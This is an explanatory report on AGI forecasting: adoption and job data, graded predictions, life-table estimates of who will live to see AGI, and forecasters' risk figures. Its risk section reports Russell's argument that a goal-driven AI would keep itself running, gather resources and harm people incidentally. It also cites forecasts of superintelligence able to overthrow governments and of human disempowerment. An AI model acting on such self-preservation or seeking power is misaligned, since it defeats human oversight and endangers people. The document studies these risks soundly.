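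Williams also thinks that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. One of them is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it is an extraordinary claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen in the next few years. That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but new evidence can raise it. Williams concludes that sceptics have to accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

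A government may only need to know the direction of change to start preparing, but someone ten years from retirement also needs to know its speed.

### How fast is today's AI spreading?

The evidence from 2026 shows only how fast today's AI is spreading. AGI might spread faster if it can do the work that adopting it requires.

More than a billion people now use AI, or about one in eight people worldwide. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting it faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried AI without measuring how much they use it or for what. After its fast start, ChatGPT apparently took about a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were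 using them on any given day.

The same gap appears at work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown a great deal since. Some historians still see nothing unusual in the pattern. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, presented at a conference in November 2026, described people as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

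US productivity is not growing unusually fast, which suggests that AI has not yet transformed ordinary work. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026).

AI could still have had a moderate effect that is hard to see in that number. The 2024 study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% for each hour people used it. At that rate, AI would need to spread to another 4% of all working hours every year to add one percentage point to annual growth. We also can't tell from the national figure how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

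Employment data can reveal effects on smaller groups, such as young workers. They are a natural group to examine because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) at Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment in the exposed group fell by 19% while the other group's stayed level, or if it fell by 10% while the other group's grew by 11%. The comparison alone can't show that AI caused the gap, because exposed jobs, such as programming, differ from other jobs in many ways.

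The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Total headcount shows no discernible fall. The timing fits an effect of AI, though other things also changed around then, including interest rates. The steady headcount is only mildly reassuring, because headcount responds slowly to cuts in hiring. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation leave each year and employers hire a fifth fewer newcomers to replace them, the occupation shrinks by only 2% in a year.

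Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which AI can't easily explain, so this comparison is a useful check on the other two studies. A weak job market could account for much of the Canadian decline. AI may still have worsened the decline in the most exposed occupations, but an effect limited to those would be hard to see in a broad average.

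The three results are compatible because the researchers measured different things in different countries. Employers may have become less willing to hire beginners for a few kinds of work while total employment has hardly changed. An experienced accountant and a graduate looking for a first accounting job could then have very different but accurate views of how fast AI is changing ordinary life.

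## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

People on both sides of these disputes have made forecasts whose dates have passed. The oldest predicted progress far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

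These failures show that people who build AI can be wrong by decades about how hard the remaining work is. They are weaker evidence about today's forecasts, because Simon and Minsky had no long series of measurements to extend. People also tend to repeat the embarrassingly optimistic predictions and forget the ones that were too cautious. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19.

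### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. He assessed each measure separately and didn't calculate an overall score. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

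| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
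| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel on both benchmarks in the table, so the typical panellist was even further off.

The largest error was in mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about 28 years before 2054, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

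He gives two reasons for his other misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a difficult benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rose from 2% to 4% in the past year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while doubling it every year gives 32%.

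Todd's verdict that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress needs some qualification. The younger, safety-minded group that Epoch AI surveyed had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The group's only large miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where its forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have had a large effect on employment or the size of the economy. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies would reach a combined revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may be too high.

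### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores an older and more formal set of forecasts. In 2022 the Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. So far, 38 of the questions have known answers.

Four of these were about AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The four results should count as fewer than four separate failures, though, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models.

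The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The two groups' median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 to 60 times as much as the machines actually did.

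Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasting AI by extending trends, at least over a few years. But the rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

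The Institute's current panel, LEAP, may be repeating the mistake. When its spring 2026 survey opened, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By 8 May, before the survey closed, it had reached 3.1 hours, already within the 3 to 4 hours the panel expected for the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every seven months from that date, as it did in earlier years, it will be about 6.7 hours at the end of December, or about 14 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate.

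The panel's longer-range forecasts for the same benchmark also look slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even at the old rate of progress, AI would reach that horizon in early 2027.

### What researchers predicted in 2016

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Those forecasts can now be checked against ten years of results. The group asked again in 2022, and in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with what AI had done by about 2023. The table shows some of the median forecast dates, with later results added.

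| Milestone | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest, if work with a mathematician counts |
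| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by about 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by November 2026 |

The laundry milestone is still unmet about five years after its forecast date. In November 2026, Ege Erdil predicted that AI-controlled robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. The theorem milestone was met forty years early, so a researcher who answered both questions in 2016 might have erred in opposite directions, and by far more on the theorem.

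By about 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the 2016 group predicted and six had come later or were overdue, so Alexander judged that the group had the pace of progress about right. His judgment depends partly on how one combines the group's answers, since another method moves the predicted date for school essays from 2023 to 2026.

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median dates and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside its 90% ranges. Some respondents can't have been following the field closely, since the group predicted that AI would reach tournament-winning poker in 2027, and it had already done so in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT passed five more of the milestones, which the group had expected to take four to ten years.

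Alexander suspects that researchers often choose a wait that sounds reasonable rather than working out a date. Respondents in both surveys put tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later; it would have moved six if everyone had repeated the same wait. An old joke about this habit, called Platt's Law, is that transformative AI is always thirty years away. The habit may partly explain why broad groups of experts put human-level AI 24 years away in both 2023 and 2026, despite everything that happened in between.

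### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. The project presented this as the most likely path, but its median dates were later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised their estimate to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. As the scenario had suggested, coding agents became much more useful, while agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users.

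The numerical predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group that Epoch AI surveyed did worse on revenue, forecasting only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. The longer-range revenue forecast had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

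Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the pace forecast by a typical run of the authors' original model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it set in 2027 would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario reaches the start of 2027 in the 21 months after publication, which would take about 32 months at the slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

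By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Then METR published its findings about Anthropic, and within a week all the project's forecasters expected that milestone in 2027. They interpret METR's figures as showing that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of the original scenario.

The August forecasts were embarrassingly wrong. They gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now estimate. Lifland and colleagues are looking for faults in the model but haven't reached firm conclusions. If AI caused half of Anthropic's speed-up, rather than the four-fifths METR guessed, the estimate would fall to about 1.45-fold, which would be less surprising.

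The forecast was too slow in August, but that doesn't show that the new dates are right. Naam calculates that the tasks AI can reliably finish in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. So the scenario appears to be far ahead of events at those two companies by task length, even though it appears to be behind Anthropic's research speed.

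### The sceptics' record

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to score them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well, though they were slightly too optimistic overall.

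Brooks predicted in 2018 that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. A stricter judge could mark the prediction wrong so far, because language models are a form of deep learning.

Brooks's predictions about machines in the physical world have done better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he scored several as correct before their deadlines because he saw no way they could fail. One was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. The leading company, Waymo, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Brooks counts Waymo's cars as driverless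 even though people sometimes give them instructions remotely, which makes his prediction easier to refute.

He also said that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them. He has not yet seen a robot do any of these reliably. He now expects the wait to be much longer, and warns that most people between 40 and 65 today will have no care workers at the end of their lives.

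Most of these successes are predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, so a care robot that arrived in 2060 would still count in favour of the 2028 prediction. Brooks's record is good evidence that he can recognise an unrealistic schedule for robots, but much weaker evidence about when a technology will arrive or about AI that works entirely on computers.

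The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also scores himself in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (Marcus). He counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and he predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. His count leaves out remarks that weren't on his list. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and Todd points out that Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

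### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel now forecasts superintelligence by 2030, though he still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities. He expects automated research to supply them. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's more urgent forecast: without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

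Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going. On this view, the timing of the revisions depended more on when people started paying attention than on when AI sped up.

Others are less persuaded. Tadepalli thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly, and Naam still rejects the projections behind the 2027 dates. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which is sooner than he argued in 2025 but still much later than Patel's.

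Brooks hasn't offered a new date. *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published three days after METR's report, compares today's machine learning to steam power. Steam transformed the world repeatedly for about two hundred years, but it was the wrong technology for aeroplanes and lost the market for cars. He argues that neural networks and reinforcement learning may similarly "run out of steam", but nobody knows when. The argument is a reason to doubt that current methods will reach superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out their doing most office work first.

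A year earlier, opinion had been moving the other way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that new models trained to reason had become much better at mathematics and coding during 2025, but not at practical tasks such as booking a flight. One senior employee of an AI company saw this as a reason to expect AGI later. Around the end of that year, Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with his prediction of no AGI by 2027. Eleven months later, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Anyone who followed prevailing opinion would have moved their forecast later and then much earlier within about a year.

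### From short-run errors to a final date

Scores like these depend heavily on who chooses the questions and decides what counts as success. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Enthusiasts do much worse here than in Todd's assessment, largely because a list of the most prominent predictions will include the most extreme ones.

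Similar predictions can get different grades. OpenAI's Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the Ledger marks that forecast as missed. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would function more like an employee that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded that prediction "fairly accurate".

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks may also not carry over to larger questions. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The tournament's next useful test comes in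 2030. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

The run of forecasts that were too slow is evidence, but weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. If five forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would miss on the same side only one time in sixteen. But recent AI forecasts aren't independent, because most were based on the assumption that progress would be slower than it has been since 2024, and that one mistake produced many errors. Some forecasters may have since dropped that assumption, including Todd, whose forecasting became more accurate once he did.

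It is also unclear how much of the wait for AGI the correction should apply to. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, which is 24 years away. If everything AGI requires happens twice as fast as they expect, the date becomes 2038. But if only half of the wait depends on the kind of progress that benchmarks measure, and the other half depends on something slower, such as collecting data from real workplaces, then doubling the speed of the first half saves six years and the date becomes 2044.

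## Would people alive today live to see it?

A forecast date for AGI matters to a person only if they are alive when AGI arrives. Death statistics give the chance that someone will be alive in any given year, so we can combine them with a forecast to estimate how likely that person is to live to see AGI.

### The formula

For each future year, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the chance that the person is still alive then, and add up the results:

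chance of living to see AGI = sum over all years of (chance AGI arrives that year × chance of being alive that year)

The second probability comes from a *life table*, which shows how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age if death rates never changed. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* uses death rates from 2023, and Social Security's trustees rely on it in their 2026 report. In this table, 91,126 of 100,000 boys reach age 50 and 64,811 reach 74. A man who turns 50 at the end of 2026 therefore has a 71% chance (64,811 ÷ 91,126) of being alive at the end of 2050. A woman of the same age has an 81% chance. The figures below are averages for men and women.

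The first chance comes from a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts. With the possibility of no AGI this century included, the forecast chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The calculation spreads each period's 20% evenly over its years, which gives about 1.5% a year until 2039, 1.8% a year in the 2040s and 0.6% a year after 2065.

The next table gives the average chance of being alive during each period, by age at the end of 2026.

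| Period | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| 2040–2050 | 99% | 96% | 84% | 39% |
| 2051–2065 | 96% | 88% | 56% | 3% |
| 2066–2100 | 78% | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| **Chance of living to see AGI** | **75%** | **64%** | **48%** | **25%** |

The last row is 20% of the sum of the four figures above it. For the 50-year-old, that is 20% of 2.40, or 48%. The other 52% consists of a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century and a 32% chance that it arrives after the person has died.

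The 10-year-old's 75% chance is close to the forecast's maximum of 80%. The calculation leaves out any chance of AGI after 2100, when some of today's children will still be alive. Extending the forecast past 2100 at 0.6% a year would add about two percentage points for the 10-year-old and nothing for the others. Women's chances are three to five points higher than men's.

The even spread within each period is a guess, because the experts gave only a few dates. But it can't be very far wrong, since the 50-year-old's chance would be 60% if AGI always arrived at the start of a period and 40% if it always arrived at the end.

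### Shorter and longer forecasts

For a short timeline, we use the AI Futures Project's November forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. We take the middle of its range, a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, and put all of that probability in 2027. We invented the rest of the distribution, spreading 40% evenly over 2028 to 2036 and assigning 10% to it never arriving.

The sceptical forecast has a median of 2100, meaning a 50% chance of AGI by then. One sceptic might spread that 50% evenly over the 74 years from 2027, at 0.676% a year. A person's chance of seeing AGI is then roughly 0.676% multiplied by the number of years they have left. A 50-year-old, who has 31.7 years left on average, would have a 21% chance. Another sceptic might think AGI is impossible before 2051 and give it a 1% chance in each year from 2051 to 2100.

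| Forecast | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 90% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| LEAP experts | 75% | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| LEAP experts, plus 20 years for effects to spread | 63% | 46% | 21% | 2% |
| Median of 2100, even spread from 2027 | 44% | 34% | 21% | 11% |
| Median of 2100, nothing before 2051 | 42% | 26% | 10% | Under 1% |

The dispute about dates makes the most difference to older people. A 70-year-old's chance of living to see AGI ranges from 85% to almost nothing, depending on the forecast. A 10-year-old has at least a 42% chance in every row, so parents can conclude from any of the forecasts that AGI could well arrive in their child's lifetime.

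Small revisions to short timelines hardly change a person's chance of living to see this kind of AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasters' medians about a year and a half earlier. If AGI is coming within the next decade anyway, a change of that size adds about three percentage points to a 70-year-old's chance of seeing it and less than one point to a 50-year-old's.

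The third row is for people who accept the LEAP experts' dates but expect AI to change daily life slowly, as electricity did. It gives the chance of still being alive 20 years after AGI arrives. A 50-year-old would have to reach 70 and then survive as many more years as today's 70-year-old must to see AGI arrive. The delay cuts the 50-year-old's chance from 48% to 21% and the 70-year-old's to nearly zero. For people over 50, how fast AI spreads can therefore matter as much as when AGI arrives.

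Some effects matter only at certain ages. By the LEAP forecast, the chance that AGI arrives before a person retires at 67 is 54% for someone who is 30 now and 26% for someone who is 50.

### How many of today's people will still be alive?

Population projections can also be used to estimate how many people alive today will still be alive in 2050. *Population Projections by Country to 2100* (Visic) gives the United Nations' projected total for that year as 9.66 billion. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives the number under 25 as 3.25 billion, all of whom will have been born after 2025. Subtracting them leaves 6.41 billion people, or 78% of the 8.23 billion who were alive in 2025 according to *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026).

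The same subtraction gives about 92% for 2035. A straight line between the published totals for 2026 and 2037 gives a population of roughly 8.87 billion in 2035, of whom about 1.29 billion will be under 10.

*Two-Thirds of the World Doesn't Exist Yet* (Szczepanski, 2026), a student paper about future tobacco deaths, divides the UN's projected population by date of birth. It finds that people born after 2024 will become the majority in 2064 and make up 87.3% of the population in 2100. Applied to the UN's projected totals, these shares imply that about 62% of the people alive in 2024 will still be alive in 2064, and about 16%, or 1.3 billion people, in 2100. A straight line between those two points gives 48% for 2075.

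An older set of projections gives almost the same result. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019) projects 2.06 billion people aged 65 or over in 2075 and 5.14 billion aged 25 to 64. If the younger group is spread evenly across those 40 years of age, 1.93 billion of them will be 50 or older. That makes 3.99 billion people who were already alive in 2025, or about 49% of that year's population. The true share would be slightly lower, because there are usually fewer people at 60 than at 30.

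These shares are high because the world's population is young. The median age was about 31 in 2020, and the United Nations expected it to reach 33 by 2030, so roughly half the people alive today are in their early thirties or younger.

### When would it become a matter for later generations?

If AGI arrives in 2050, nearly four in five people alive today will live to see it, and they will make up most of the world's population at the time. If it arrives in the late 2050s, the LEAP forecast's overall median, about 70% of people alive today will still be living.

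Most people alive today will have died by about 2073, so they won't see AGI if it arrives later than that. Another cutoff is 2064, when people born after 2024 become the majority. If AGI arrives after that, most of those affected would be people who don't exist yet. This date depends on birth rates as well as deaths. Szczepanski puts it at 2048 for sub-Saharan Africa, where populations are growing fast, and after 2100 for China, where the population is shrinking.

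According to the American life table, someone who is now 70 has a 50% chance of living to about 2043. For someone who is now 50, the year is about 2060; for a 30-year-old, 2080; and for a 10-year-old, 2099. If AI surpassed human intelligence in 2065, the 50-year-old probably wouldn't live to see it, but their children probably would.

These cutoffs are for a known date, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Even if a forecast's median is well after 2073, many living people can still have a fair chance of seeing AGI, because some of the forecast's probability falls earlier. Applying the formula to the world population, with straight lines between the shares above, gives a randomly chosen person alive today about a 57% chance of seeing AGI under the LEAP forecast and about a 30% chance under the sceptical forecast that starts in 2027. A forecaster who thinks AGI is mainly a matter for later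 generations has to be fairly confident that it won't arrive before the 2070s, which is a much stronger claim than doubting that it will arrive by 2030.

### What the calculation assumes

Estimates of how long people will live are more reliable than estimates of when AI might surpass human intelligence. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* describes population change as far more predictable than technological advance, at least in the short and medium term. The results still depend on several assumptions.

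The life table keeps death rates at their 2023 level for the rest of the century, but they will probably fall. The United Nations expects global life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, and its population projections already include that improvement. If a 50-year-old faced the death rates of someone three years younger for the rest of their life, their chance of seeing AGI under the LEAP forecast would rise from 48% to 51%.

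The table also describes average Americans, who live somewhat longer than the world average. A person's present health changes the result very little at 30, since nearly everyone survives the next few decades, but it matters a great deal at 70. A healthy 70-year-old woman might expect much better odds than the table gives, and a man of that age with serious heart disease much worse.

Another assumption is that there will be no major medical advance. A treatment that slowed ageing would raise every figure for older people, especially in the rows with late dates. Some people expect AI to provide one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The calculation stops on the day AGI arrives, so it leaves out both longer lives and deaths that AI might cause afterwards.

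Multiplying the two chances is correct only if they are independent, meaning that a person's chance of living to a given date doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But faster progress in AI could improve medicine and help people live longer, and a major war could delay AGI and kill many people who would otherwise have lived to see it. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2060. A 50-year-old has about a 90% chance of reaching the first date and a 50% chance of reaching the second, so the formula gives 70%. If AGI would arrive as late as 2060 only because of a war, and the war cut the chance of surviving until then to 40%, the right answer would instead be 65%.

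## How large is the risk to one person?

AI that surpasses human intelligence could kill someone who lives to see it, take away their income or freedom, or add decades to their life. Forecasters have estimated how likely each of these is. Their estimates of the worst outcomes vary too much to use as exact odds, but they can still show whether the risk is closer to that of driving or of a serious illness.

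### How AI could harm a person

Many safety researchers worry most about loss of human control. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts showed researchers a version of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for this concern. The argument is about a system that is very good at making decisions in pursuit of a goal. People can't specify everything they value, so the goal will be slightly wrong. Whatever the goal is, the system has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it succeed. It will also tend to push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. If the goal is to make as much steel as possible and doesn't mention clean air, the system could pollute the air until people choke, without any intent to harm them. Of the 1,322 researchers who judged this argument, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14%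 thought the problem was unreal or unimportant.

People could also use AI to do harm on purpose. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the example of terrorists using it to create deadly pathogens. AI could make war more dangerous too. If armies automate their weapons to keep up with rivals, people may not have time to stop an accident from escalating.

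A person could survive all this and still be much worse off. If machines do a job better for less money, the people who do it lose wages or their jobs, though the evidence so far is limited to weaker hiring of beginners in some occupations. People could lose political influence for a similar reason. Governments have to take some account of citizens whose taxes, labour and military service they need, and machines could replace much of what citizens provide. AI also makes it cheaper to watch and censor a whole population.

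Researchers also worry about these less deadly harms. When AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them about the next thirty years, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about false information, 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% about economic inequality. As many (73%) had the same level of concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, as about authoritarian control.

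### What LEAP's forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round of LEAP, its standing panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it will be by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will be by 2031. Multiplying these by 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

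Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Almost everyone would survive it. If it killed 50 people chosen at random from the world's population, a given person's chance of dying would be about one in 160 million.

The Institute also asked about a global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War, by comparison, killed about 3% of the world's population. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe of this size.

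| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. A world where AI could do all office work by 2030 but robots were still clumsy would fall between them. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would estimate a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2050.

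In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe this large from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

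Fraud is much more likely than a catastrophe to affect an ordinary person. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Averaged over about 340 million people, the median forecasts mean losses would rise from roughly $60 per person in 2025 to $135 with slow progress or $205 with rapid progress. Most people would lose nothing in a given year, but some would lose their savings. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to make fraud more common.

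The panel also considered political freedom. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian in its Democracy Index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. These figures imply that citizens of a country picked at random from the eight have at least a 7% chance of living under an authoritarian government by then. AI wouldn't be responsible for all of that risk, since some democracies could fail for other reasons.

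### Estimates of human extinction

LEAP's question covers any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. AI Impacts asked about a worse outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median researcher gave future AI advances a 5% chance of causing it. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high numbers. By Kauk's count, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

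The answers are hard to use for a personal estimate. The question has no deadline, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 2500. It also combines death with disempowerment. If AI took permanent control but left people alive and comfortable, that would count as much as extinction.

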